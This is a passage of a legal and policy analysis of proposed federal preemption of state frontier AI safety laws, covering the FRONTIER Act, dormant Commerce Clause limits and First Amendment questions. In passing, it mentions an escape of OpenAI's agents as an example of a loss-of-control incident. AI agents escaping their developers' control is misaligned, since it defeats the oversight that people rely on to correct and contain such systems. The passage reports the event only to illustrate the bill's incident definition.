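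On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Four other members from both parties joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

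The ban would have covered what a developer does before deployment. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that states could still have regulated how people use AI and enforced general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Trahan's office said that the draft would override California's law on disclosing training data and would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. The ban would almost certainly have covered any state requirement that developers demonstrate safety before release.

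Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight committees. They put the safety rules for the most powerful models in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on July 23.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows heavily from state laws, including the same threshold of 10^26 operations, the same figures for catastrophic risk and nearly the same definition of "deploy". Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, register, and undergo a yearly audit. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which no state does now.

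The bill improves on the state laws in at least two ways. It defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, so it would cover many well-funded companies that fall below the states' $500 million revenue threshold. It also counts any loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt. The escape of OpenAI's agents would very likely have qualified.

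Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a federally licensed assessor. The assessor would judge whether the developer's safeguards are sufficient for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

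The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. A first order could last 45 days and a final order 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order after making a new finding. A company that violated an order would face penalties of up to $10 million per day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

This is a power to block a model, but the sponsors' summary does not mention any requirement that developers get approval before release. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.

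### What Section 9(b) would leave to the states

Section 9(b) of the July text forbids states to "adopt or enforce" any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits or verification, and incident reporting. According to the sponsors' summary, the clause targets laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

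The word "new" could cause a dispute, because California might argue that its duties, which have applied since January 2026, are not new. The words "or enforce" and the sponsors' summary suggest that existing duties would be covered too, but the summary is not part of the law. Congress could prevent the dispute by deleting "new".

The clause's definition of outside auditing includes any requirement that a developer obtain certification "or other approval as a condition of" releasing a model. It would clearly preempt a rule requiring a licensed auditor's certificate, like the one in the early version of SB 1047, and probably a rule requiring a state official's approval. The definition covers assessment by any "person" other than the developer, and the drafters seem to have thought of a state as a person, since the clause on disclosure mentions "any State, member of the public, or other person".

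A law that only sets a safety standard for release is not on the list, and it requires no disclosure, outside audit or incident report. The July text would therefore override the mild laws that states have enacted but apparently not the stricter standard that two governors rejected. The sponsors may not have intended this, since they wrote the clause with the existing laws in mind.

A developer would still have two arguments against such a standard. First, another part of Section 9 protects state rules on the use of AI only if they impose no substantive obligations on developers regarding "release", which suggests that Congress wanted to keep states out of release decisions. Second, the developer could argue that Congress had balanced benefits against risks and left emergency stops to one federal official, so a state ban would obstruct that plan. In *Geier*, the Supreme Court allowed an argument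 of this kind even though the federal statute had its own preemption clause. A state would answer that Congress listed what it wanted to preempt and did not include release standards. The state probably has the better reading, but a legislature could not be sure that a court would adopt it.

A state would find it difficult to enforce a bare standard, because it could not demand new safety reports or audits to support it. But the bill would let state attorneys general opt in to receive the federal reports, which a state might use as evidence. The attorneys general could also enforce many of the federal duties themselves, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day violation could cost a developer $30 million, far more than the state laws allow for one violation.

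Section 9's ban would also protect anyone who builds an AI model, while the bill's federal duties would apply only to frontier developers. If someone trained a dangerous model using less computing power than the bill's threshold, states could not require reports on its catastrophic risks, and the federal duties would not apply either. The Under Secretary could not close this gap, because the bill lets that official raise the threshold but not lower it.

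The bill would also leave a one-year gap in which California could not enforce its framework duty and no federal duty had replaced it. The bill gives no separate start date for Section 9, so the ban on state rules would apply as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. Congress could close the gap by adding one sentence that delays preemption until the federal duties begin.

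### The November rewrite

On November 19, Trahan's office outlined a proposal to convert Section 9(b) to "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by November 29. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, as Lau and colleagues report, citing Politico. The proposal would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

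A federal floor would protect state laws that set a release standard or require prior approval, because the federal bill does neither. It would be harder to apply to state laws that cover the same subjects as the federal one. For example, a state might give developers less time to report an incident but define reportable incidents more narrowly. A court might reach different answers depending on whether it compared the laws as a whole or duty by duty, so the final text should specify which comparison to make.

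The table below shows how the three House texts would apply to the five levels of state requirement. The last column is based on Trahan's outline, assuming the bill will match it.

| State requirement | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | FRONTIER Act outline, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Displaced for three years | Displaced | Survives if more protective |
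| Plan duty | Displaced for three years | Duty to publish the plan displaced; duty to follow it open to dispute | Survives if more protective |
| Audit duty | Displaced for three years | Displaced | Survives if more protective |
| Release standard | Very likely displaced for three years | Probably survives | Survives |
| Prior approval | Very likely displaced for three years | Displaced if a licensed body approves; probably displaced if the state does | Survives |

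### The Senate talks and Anthropic's proposal

In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz, both Republicans, were negotiating a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would have required developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also have let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, though developers could have challenged the decision in federal court. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan.

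The senators had published no text by mid-September, so nobody outside the talks could tell which state laws would survive. They were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. If Congress gave federal officials such a power, a state release standard would probably be easier to challenge than under the FRONTIER Act, because those officials would be deciding the same question as the state about the same model.

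Anthropic wants Congress to go further. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to their own advantage. The plan's effect on state laws would depend on the preemption clause Congress attached.

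### One national rule or state experiments

Supporters of a single national rule argue that 50 different sets of requirements would be expensive to follow, especially for start-ups. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, says states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

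The estimate comes from an advocate and deserves little weight. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, as Broadband Breakfast points out. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it doesn't isolate the cost of three frontier safety laws. Those laws place their heaviest duties on large companies, so the argument about start-ups applies poorly to them.

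The cost argument is much stronger against laws that require approval before release. When Trump signed the order, he said companies could "forget it" if they had to get 50 approvals from 50 states. Even two states could cause serious problems if they required different tests or reached opposite decisions about the same model. States could reduce the problem by accepting each other's approvals, but a developer would still need approval from the first state.

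Another argument for a national rule is that federal agencies, unlike states, hold classified information about weapons and foreign threats and can test whether a model reveals it. This is a good reason for the federal government to do some of the testing, but a weaker reason to stop states from acting now, since federal reviews of new models are still voluntary. The administration's warning about falling behind China also applies to any rule that delays a release, including a federal one.

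The traditional case for state experiments comes from Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state could try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. That argument fits frontier AI badly because, if developers follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, the rule affects the whole country and no unregulated states are left for comparison.

States and Congress can still learn from the mistakes of earlier state laws. The FRONTIER Act would require yearly audits, as Illinois does, and it avoids California's narrow definition of a safety incident, which excluded the Hugging Face hack. If the 2025 ban on state AI laws had become law, Congress would not have had this experience to draw on.

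States can also act faster than Congress. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that he had not seen "a serious AI bill" reach the House floor, according to Saxena. He and 106 other Democrats had just asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. Preemption also has opponents in both parties. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter".

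A federal floor, which states could exceed, would keep most of the benefits of state experiments but would not give the industry the single set of rules it wants. A ceiling, which states could not exceed, would provide that, and it would be easier to defend if the federal standard were demanding and officials could update it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has stronger duties than any state law, but it limits updates because its computing threshold can only go up.

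### What the November 2026 elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. They will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress begins in January, according to Lau and colleagues. An NBC exit poll found that more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice.

The result makes a federal ceiling less likely, and Trahan's move to a floor two weeks later fits the new balance of power. But Democrats cannot pass a floor alone. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Trump could also veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats are up to 31 votes short of that in the House and 11 short in the Senate.

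Democrats are also divided. Trahan herself had co-written the three-year ban in June. Incoming House committee leaders have also lobbied against creating a special panel on AI, because it would take work away from their committees. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January.

State elections may matter sooner. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. They also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under the existing frontier laws, so a state that copied those laws would depend on its attorney general's willingness to sue. A Democratic governor does not guarantee a strict law, since Newsom and Hochul, both Democrats, rejected a release standard.

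## How far a state may regulate developers and releases beyond its borders

Even if Congress leaves state AI laws alone, a developer can argue that one state is regulating companies and customers in the other 49. This argument relies mainly on the dormant Commerce Clause. A court would first check whether the law discriminates against businesses from other states, then whether it directly controls what happens elsewhere, and finally whether its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive. Much depends on which event the drafter chooses as the trigger for the developer's duty.

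### Laws that favor local companies

Courts almost always strike down a state law that favors local companies over out-of-state ones. In *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, a panel discussion hosted by the venture capital firm a16z, the appellate lawyer Paul Mezzina cites New Jersey's ban on other states' garbage in its landfills and Hawaii's tax breaks for liquor made from Hawaiian crops. A state can save such a law only by showing that no even-handed rule would achieve the same legitimate aim.

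The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois impose the same duties wherever a developer has its headquarters, and a release standard could easily do the same. But a rule that developers must use a testing laboratory in the state would invite the objection that succeeded in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), the case that gave Pike balancing its name. The Supreme Court struck down an Arizona order requiring cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there, because it forced work into Arizona that companies could do more efficiently elsewhere.

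Reciprocal deals between states can also create legal problems. Mississippi once refused milk from a Louisiana plant because Louisiana had not agreed to accept Mississippi's milk in return, although inspectors had found nothing wrong with the plant's milk. The Supreme Court struck down that rule in *Great A&P Tea Co. v. Cottrell* (1976), a case recounted in *The Obstruction Doctrine* (Frazier 2026). A state that accepts another's safety approvals should therefore base that decision on whether the other state's testing is good enough, not on whether the other state accepts its approvals in return.

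### What the Supreme Court decided about pork

The leading case on even-handed laws is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale there of whole pork from breeding pigs kept in stalls too small for them to lie down or turn around, or from those pigs' offspring. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. Two farm groups sued, but they conceded that the law treated California farmers the same as those in other states.

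The groups argued that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state. All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Gorsuch wrote that many state laws, perhaps most, influence behavior elsewhere. Income taxes lead people to move, for example, and environmental laws affect where companies build factories.

The farm groups had relied on older cases about prices. In one, New York had barred milk from other states unless the farmers who produced it received New York's minimum price. In another, Connecticut had required out-of-state beer companies to promise that their Connecticut prices were no higher than their prices in neighboring states. Gorsuch explained that both states had discriminated against out-of-state businesses by depriving them of a competitive advantage.

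In a footnote, the Court left room for another limit, on state laws that directly regulate transactions taking place wholly elsewhere. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), four justices concluded that Illinois had done this by requiring companies to register certain takeover offers even when nobody involved had any connection to the state. Gorsuch distinguished that law from Proposition 12, which covers only pork that companies choose to sell in California. He added that the limit may come from the boundaries between equal states rather than from the Commerce Clause.

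A state may therefore set conditions on sales to its own residents, even if a company has to change how it works in another state to meet them. It is much less clear when a state may regulate that work directly.

### Drug prices and truck dealers

The Eighth Circuit's *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General* (2025) shows how a state law meant to protect residents can reach too far beyond the state's borders. Minnesota had banned manufacturers from imposing "excessive" price increases on generic drugs sold to consumers in the state. Manufacturers usually sell these drugs in bulk to national wholesalers and do not control where the drugs end up. The manufacturers that sued through their trade group were not Minnesota companies, and neither were the three largest wholesalers.

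Minnesota conceded that it could penalize a Colorado manufacturer for the price it charged a New Jersey distributor if the drugs later reached Minnesota. The court held that this was probably unconstitutional. It read *Ross* as preserving the rule against controlling prices in other states, did not require proof of discrimination, and compared Minnesota's law to the Illinois takeover statute. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Denies Rehearing of Minnesota Drug Price Law Pause* (2025) reported that the court refused to rehear the case in August 2025. The case ended that November in an agreed judgment.

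Other courts have disagreed about similar laws. The Congressional Research Service's *State Actions to Lower Drug Prices* contrasts the Fourth Circuit's 2018 decision to strike down Maryland's law with an Illinois trial judge's 2025 refusal to suspend that state's law. The Illinois case is now before the Seventh Circuit, where the state filed its brief in July 2026. Georgetown Law's *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Raoul* lists no decision. The Seventh Circuit's ruling will matter to anyone drafting a release rule for Illinois because it will bind federal trial courts there.

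A release standard does not set prices, so the main reasoning in the Minnesota case would not apply to it, but the comparison with the takeover statute might. If a state penalized a deal over a model between two out-of-state companies because the model later reached a resident, a developer would cite the Colorado manufacturer.

The First Circuit decided an even closer parallel in July 2026, *Rhode Island Truck Center, LLC v. Daimler Trucks North America, LLC*. Rhode Island lets a vehicle dealer object when a manufacturer plans to open another dealership nearby, and it appears to be the only state that extends this right to new dealerships across its border. Daimler gave a franchise to a truck dealer in Massachusetts without notifying its existing dealer in East Providence. The East Providence dealer wanted a state board to make Daimler remove the new dealership.

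The court accepted that, after *Ross*, practical effects in another state do not make a law invalid. But it held that Rhode Island would directly regulate a Massachusetts transaction if it made Daimler seek approval for it. *First Circuit Rejects Rhode Island's Cross-Border Dealer Reach*, by the law firm Barack Ferrazzano, says the judges also considered the law's protection of local dealers, its weak connection to the Massachusetts business, and the risk of conflicting duties. An AI safety law would not protect local dealers, but the other two concerns could apply.

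The remedy mattered too. Another law firm, Seyfarth, notes that a claim for damages alone might have raised a different question. A state AI law would be legally safer if any court order under it stopped a developer from serving that state's residents but didn't require it to withdraw the model everywhere.

In October 2025 the same court had upheld Massachusetts's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced on July 1 that the Supreme Court had declined to review that decision (*AG Campbell Secures Final Victory In Triumph Foods Lawsuit*, 2026). Under these rulings, Massachusetts could keep a product out of its own shops, but Rhode Island could not require approval for a dealership in Massachusetts. The rulings do not bind courts in California, New York or Illinois. The Colorado court never decided xAI's claim that the state was regulating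 conduct outside its borders.

### Four ways to trigger a duty

A state could make a developer's duty begin with training or with release, and it could limit either one to its own territory.

| Event that triggers the duty | What the state would regulate | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Training in the state | Work done on its own territory | Probably valid, but developers can train elsewhere |
| Training anywhere | Work done mostly in other states | Vulnerable without a strong link to the state |
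| Release anywhere | Transactions between outsiders, among others | Probably invalid for releases unconnected to the state |
| Release to the state's residents | Products and services offered in the state | Strongest, especially for models on the developer's own computers |

A law that applies to models trained in the state is the easiest to defend. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's memo, concludes that states are on "relatively firm ground" when they regulate AI developed, deployed or sold within their borders. But developers can easily avoid a law based on where training happens. A company with engineers in San Francisco can rent computers in Texas, so the statute would have to specify whether the engineers' location or the computers' location counts. The law also wouldn't cover a model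 trained in Texas and sold to Californians.

A duty triggered by training anywhere would close that gap but carry much greater legal risk. The memo gives the example of North Dakota regulating AI development in other states to make AI safe. Having some employees or doing some business in North Dakota might not be enough of a connection to justify regulating a developer this way. *Ross* repeats an old rule that a state may punish acts committed elsewhere if they were intended to cause harm inside the state and did. A developer training an untested model does not intend harm, and none has happened yet.

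A state takes the greatest legal risk if its law applies to a model's release anywhere. William Jay, another lawyer on a16z's panel, objects to laws that bar a developer from marketing a model anywhere until it has filed disclosures with one state. The paperwork may be light, but Jay calls the requirement "the camel's nose into the tent" because a company would need one state's permission to do business in the others. Requiring approval instead of disclosures would make this problem worse. The approval in the Rhode Island case concerned a single dealership, while an approval requirement for models could delay a release in all 50 states.

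SB 53 has a version of this problem because it does not limit its transparency reports to models deployed in California. Allon Kedem, a third panelist, notes that courts may read such a limit into a general law to avoid a constitutional conflict. Rhode Island's highest court did not do so because it found the statute too clear to narrow. California's wording leaves more room for a narrow reading, but a new bill could avoid the question by adding "to a person in this state" after "deploy".

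Of the possible triggers, a law that applies upon release to a state's residents would most closely resemble Proposition 12, California's pork law. The wording still matters, as Mezzina shows with a variation on that law. California may ban the sale of pork from mistreated pigs, but banning the mistreatment of pigs anywhere if their meat later reaches California would raise serious questions. A drafter should likewise forbid offering residents a model that has failed the test, rather than forbid training or releasing such a model anywhere if residents might eventually use it.

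Indirect sales are a harder case. The version of New York's RAISE Act that passed in 2025 covered models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, point out that a developer elsewhere could be liable because another company used its model to build a service for New Yorkers. If a Seattle developer licensed the model to a Texas company, the case would closely resemble the Colorado manufacturer's sale to New Jersey. The statute could avoid this problem by regulating the company that serves New Yorkers, or by covering the original developer only if it agreed to supply them.

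Published weights make this difficulty worse. A state could probably require evidence of safety before a developer offers the weights for download to the state's residents. Its case would be weaker if the developer had blocked those residents and someone in another state gave them a copy. The law should therefore depend on what the developer itself offers and whether it took reasonable steps to keep the model out of the state.

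A challenger could also invoke other parts of the Constitution. Jay's example is an Idaho law fining anyone who travels from Virginia to England, drinks a pint and eats stinky cheese. The fine would violate the Due Process Clause because Idaho has no connection to the trip. According to the Federalist Society, Justice Brett Kavanaugh raised three further provisions in *Ross*, including the one that requires states to respect each other's laws. Limiting the duty to a developer's own dealings with the state's residents would help against these arguments too.

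### California's advantage over Illinois and New York

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California, so California can regulate much of their work as conduct within its own borders. If a company's staff in San Francisco test a model or use it to write software, California can regulate that activity before the model is sold to any resident. Illinois could set conditions on offering the model in Chicago, but it would have much less basis for regulating what staff do with it in a San Francisco office.

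Courts may also trust California's motives more when it regulates AI, because its rules put its own jobs and tax revenue at risk. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor explained that courts can defer to state safety rules partly because the burden usually falls on local businesses, which can complain to their own legislators. Proposition 12, California's pork law, survived even though most of its costs fell on farmers who could not vote in the state. Illinois and New York are closer to California's position in the pork case, since a strict AI rule there would mostly burden companies based elsewhere.

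California cannot, however, regulate everything a company does just because it is headquartered there. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), the Ninth Circuit struck down the part of a California law that required sellers living in the state to pay artists a royalty on art sold in other states. That decision came before *Ross*, and the court might rule differently now. Until it does, California would be safer regulating how OpenAI tests a model in San Francisco than forbidding OpenAI to sell the model to someone in Ohio.

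### How the justices split on balancing

A law that passes the first two tests must also survive *Pike* balancing. The justices in *Ross* disagreed about whether courts could weigh the pork law's costs against its benefits, and about whether the farm groups had alleged a burden large enough to trigger the balancing.

| Justices | Could a court weigh the costs against the benefits? | Did the farm groups allege a substantial burden? | Result |
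|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Law survives |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Law survives |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Law survives |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Case goes back to the lower court |

California won even though six justices thought courts could do the balancing and five thought the alleged burden was substantial. Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought animal welfare and money could not be compared. Gorsuch quoted Justice Antonin Scalia, who had compared such a task to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy."

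Gorsuch, writing for four justices, found no substantial burden because farmers could change all their farms, keep separate herds for California, or stop selling there. They could also pass on at least some of the cost to Californians. The Arnold & Porter memo treats this passage as the opinion of the Court, which overstates its authority. Five justices disagreed with the passage, but Mezzina thinks lower courts may still have to follow it under a rule for finding the controlling view when the justices divide.

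Justice Amy Coney Barrett's vote could be the most important in an AI case. In *Ross*, she found the burden on pork producers substantial but could not compare it with the law's benefits. Courts are more used to weighing the prevention of deaths than the prevention of cruelty to pigs, since judges have long compared the cost of highway rules with the accidents they avoid. If Barrett found that AI safety could be weighed against economic cost, there could be five votes to send a similar case back for balancing. The state could still win, because a court would strike down the law only if the burden were *clearly* excessive in relation to the benefits.

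### One model for the whole country

Opponents of state AI laws argue that developers can't adapt a frontier model for one state as easily as farmers can raise some of their pigs to one state's standards. A developer trains one model at great expense and offers it nationwide. If Illinois demands changes, the developer may have to make them for everyone, so the strictest state would effectively decide what people in the other 49 can use.

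Much of this argument comes from people with a stake in the outcome. Perault and Ramaswamy work for a16z, which invests in AI companies. Arnold & Porter wrote its memo for the American Innovators Network, which advocates for technology start-ups. Frazier's paper comes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank funded by private donations. Their estimates of cost and harm therefore deserve some skepticism, though their interests do not make them wrong.

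Perault and Ramaswamy claim that AI developers lack the choices that pork farmers had in *Ross*. They argue that publishers of open-weight models cannot withdraw from one state because they cannot control where copies go, and that a developer cannot assess a model's risks only for New York. They add that many users pay nothing, so developers have no price to raise for them. They anticipate the reply that offering a free product is just a preferred way of doing business, which *Ross* does not protect. They answer that, under that reasoning, New York could end free access nationwide.

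The point about open weights is strong, but the others are weaker against a release condition limited to large developers. Large developers also sell subscriptions and API access, so they can recover some costs. They must test the whole model, but they can use most of the results in every state. Start-ups are a particular concern in the paper, but few would reach the $500 million revenue threshold.

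Frazier goes further and proposes an "obstruction doctrine", under which courts would strike down state laws that close off national markets, divide a subject that needs one national rule, or hinder a sustained federal effort. The doctrine draws on *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925), which arose after Washington State refused to let a man run buses between Seattle and Portland because it thought the route already had enough transport. Frazier argues that both the RAISE Act and SB 1047 would fail under this doctrine.

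No court has adopted the doctrine, and Frazier acknowledges it needs more support. *Buck* also fits AI safety laws poorly, because Justice Brandeis objected that Washington State was limiting competition rather than protecting safety. Frazier claims a developer cannot train a model to satisfy New York, California and other states at once, but New York's current law largely follows California's, so there is little sign of such a conflict so far.

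The better precedent for a national rule is *Southern Pacific v. Arizona* (1945). Arizona limited passenger trains to 14 cars and freight trains to 70, when freight trains elsewhere often had more than 125. Railroads had to break up long trains and reassemble them, which cost over $1 million and delayed traffic. The Supreme Court struck down the limits. In *Ross*, Gorsuch distinguished cases like this one because they concerned trucks and trains rather than pigs.

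An AI model is probably more like the pigs than the trains. Arizona disrupted trains that were only passing through, whereas Illinois could block a model for its own residents without stopping an Ohio developer from serving users in Iowa. The comparison with trains would be much stronger if a developer could prove that it could not block the model in Illinois.

In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge in New York struck down a state law on sexual material online, largely because publishers could not tell which readers were New Yorkers. *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog that discloses no outside funding, argues that this assumption is out of date. Websites can now estimate where users are, check identities, and turn off features state by state.

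The essay relies mainly on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify users' ages and stressed how much the internet had changed. *Paxton* was a free speech case, so it does not settle what counts as a burden on commerce. Mezzina describes a more direct example, a California law requiring captions on online videos. When CNN challenged the law, California answered that CNN could identify visitors from the state and add captions only for them.

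The essay is persuasive about chatbots and APIs, which developers can restrict by location, at least roughly. It says little about published weights, where Perault and Ramaswamy have the better argument. A court should therefore examine each kind of release separately. The developer of a hosted chatbot would have to show why it could not limit the restriction to Illinois.

### Putting figures on the balance

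The farm groups in *Ross* alleged that Proposition 12 would raise the cost of producing a pig by about $13, or 9.2 percent, and cost producers $290 million to $348 million in total. No comparable figure exists for a frontier safety law. Perault and Ramaswamy cite an official estimate that AB 1018, a California bill on discriminatory automated decisions, might cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but that estimate covers California's own local agencies, so it is little help in judging the burden on other states.

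A hypothetical example shows which facts would matter. Suppose Illinois, with about 4 percent of the US population, requires a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue to pass a safety test before offering a new model to residents. The test costs $20 million and delays the release by two months. Without the delay, the model would earn the developer an extra $600 million a year, spread across the country in proportion to population.

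| | Delay only in Illinois | Delay nationwide |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of testing | $20 million | $20 million |
| Revenue lost in two months | $4 million | $100 million |
| Total | $24 million | $120 million |
| Share of annual revenue | 1.2% | 6% |

The total is five times higher if the developer cannot confine the delay to Illinois. The developer would also have to show that its losses harm the interstate market, since four justices in *Ross* did not think the cost of changing a company's methods was enough. If rivals with tested models took its customers, the market as a whole might lose little.

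The test's benefit would be a lower chance of a disaster that may never happen. If the disaster would kill 10,000 people, spread evenly across the country, and each life is valued at $13 million, roughly the figure that federal regulators use, the national loss would be $130 billion and Illinois's share $5.2 billion. The test would then have to reduce the chance of the disaster by about 0.5 percentage points to be worth $24 million to Illinois, and by about 2.3 points to be worth $120 million.

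The result depends heavily on the kind of disaster. If a disaster caused $1 billion in property damage and no deaths, Illinois's share would be only $40 million, and even the cheaper version of the rule would have to cut the risk by 60 percentage points. The calculation would favor Illinois much more if an attack were likely to hit Chicago, or if a court counted lives saved in other states. A state should not rely on a court doing so, because the Pike test refers to *local* benefits.

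Nobody can currently measure whether a test reduces the risk by 2 percentage points, half a point or nothing, so the outcome may depend on how much proof a court demands. Developers would cite *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), in which the Supreme Court struck down Iowa's ban on 65-foot trucks that neighboring states allowed. Evidence had shown that those trucks were no more dangerous than the 55-foot trucks Iowa permitted.

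Iowa's claim failed because courts could check it against years of accident data. No such record exists for catastrophic AI risks, and the Supreme Court has been more lenient when a danger is poorly understood. In *Maine v. Taylor* (1986), it let Maine ban imports of live baitfish because of parasites that might harm local fish, even though the law discriminated against other states. In *Ross*, even the farm groups conceded that states may often regulate "imperfectly understood" health risks from goods sold within their borders.

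Perault and Ramaswamy object that the RAISE Act and AB 1018 require paperwork with no proven connection to safety. That objection applies more strongly to a disclosure duty than to a release standard, which would at least keep models that fail its test from reaching residents. A stricter law may therefore impose a larger burden but have a benefit that is easier to explain.

A legislature can improve its position by collecting evidence before passing the law. The most useful evidence may come from the developers' own safety plans. A company that has promised to delay a dangerous release would struggle to persuade a judge that a state law requiring the same delay has no safety benefit.

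## Whether a release condition violates freedom of speech

A release rule that applies only within a state's borders can still violate the First Amendment. Developers can argue that a law compels them to speak if it makes them publish information about a model's risks. They can also argue that forbidding release until a model passes a test restrains speech in advance, because a model consists of code and produces text and images.

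The first claim mainly threatens requirements for disclosure, plans and audits, and the second threatens release standards and prior approval. A stricter law is not always more vulnerable, because a state may find it harder to defend a rule that makes companies publish their opinions about a danger than one that regulates the danger itself.

### Three tests for compelled statements

Courts use three tests for laws that compel companies to disclose information, and the choice of test often decides the case. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes them roughly as follows.

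| Test | When it applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The state dictates the content of speech that is not commercial | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which states rarely manage to prove |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
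| *Zauderer* | Purely factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers to add that fact. Courts later applied the test to many other factual disclosures by businesses, including cigarette warnings and labels showing where meat came from.

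*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made the lenient *Zauderer* test less dependable. California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because the notice described the state's services instead of the centers' own, and partly because abortion is controversial. Companies now argue that even a true statement falls outside the test if people disagree about its subject. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disputed the risk. Experts disagree at least as much about whether AI models could cause a catastrophe.

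In two 2024 cases, the Ninth Circuit decided that reports required by California were not commercial speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it blocked a law that made social media companies report on how they handled hate speech, misinformation and other categories chosen by the state. The judges suggested that California could still make companies publish the policies they already had. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children. California pointed out that those reports were confidential, but the court held that the First Amendment can apply even if only the government sees the report.

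The second case is a problem for the frontier laws because it also involved companies' assessments of their own products. A state would answer that the children's law made companies judge whether other people's speech was harmful, whereas a frontier developer assesses whether its software can help someone carry out an attack.

### xAI's challenge to California's training data law

The leading AI case on compelled speech concerns AB 2013, California's law on training data. A developer that offers a generative AI system to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets it used. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the datasets include copyrighted or personal information, and when the developer collected the data.

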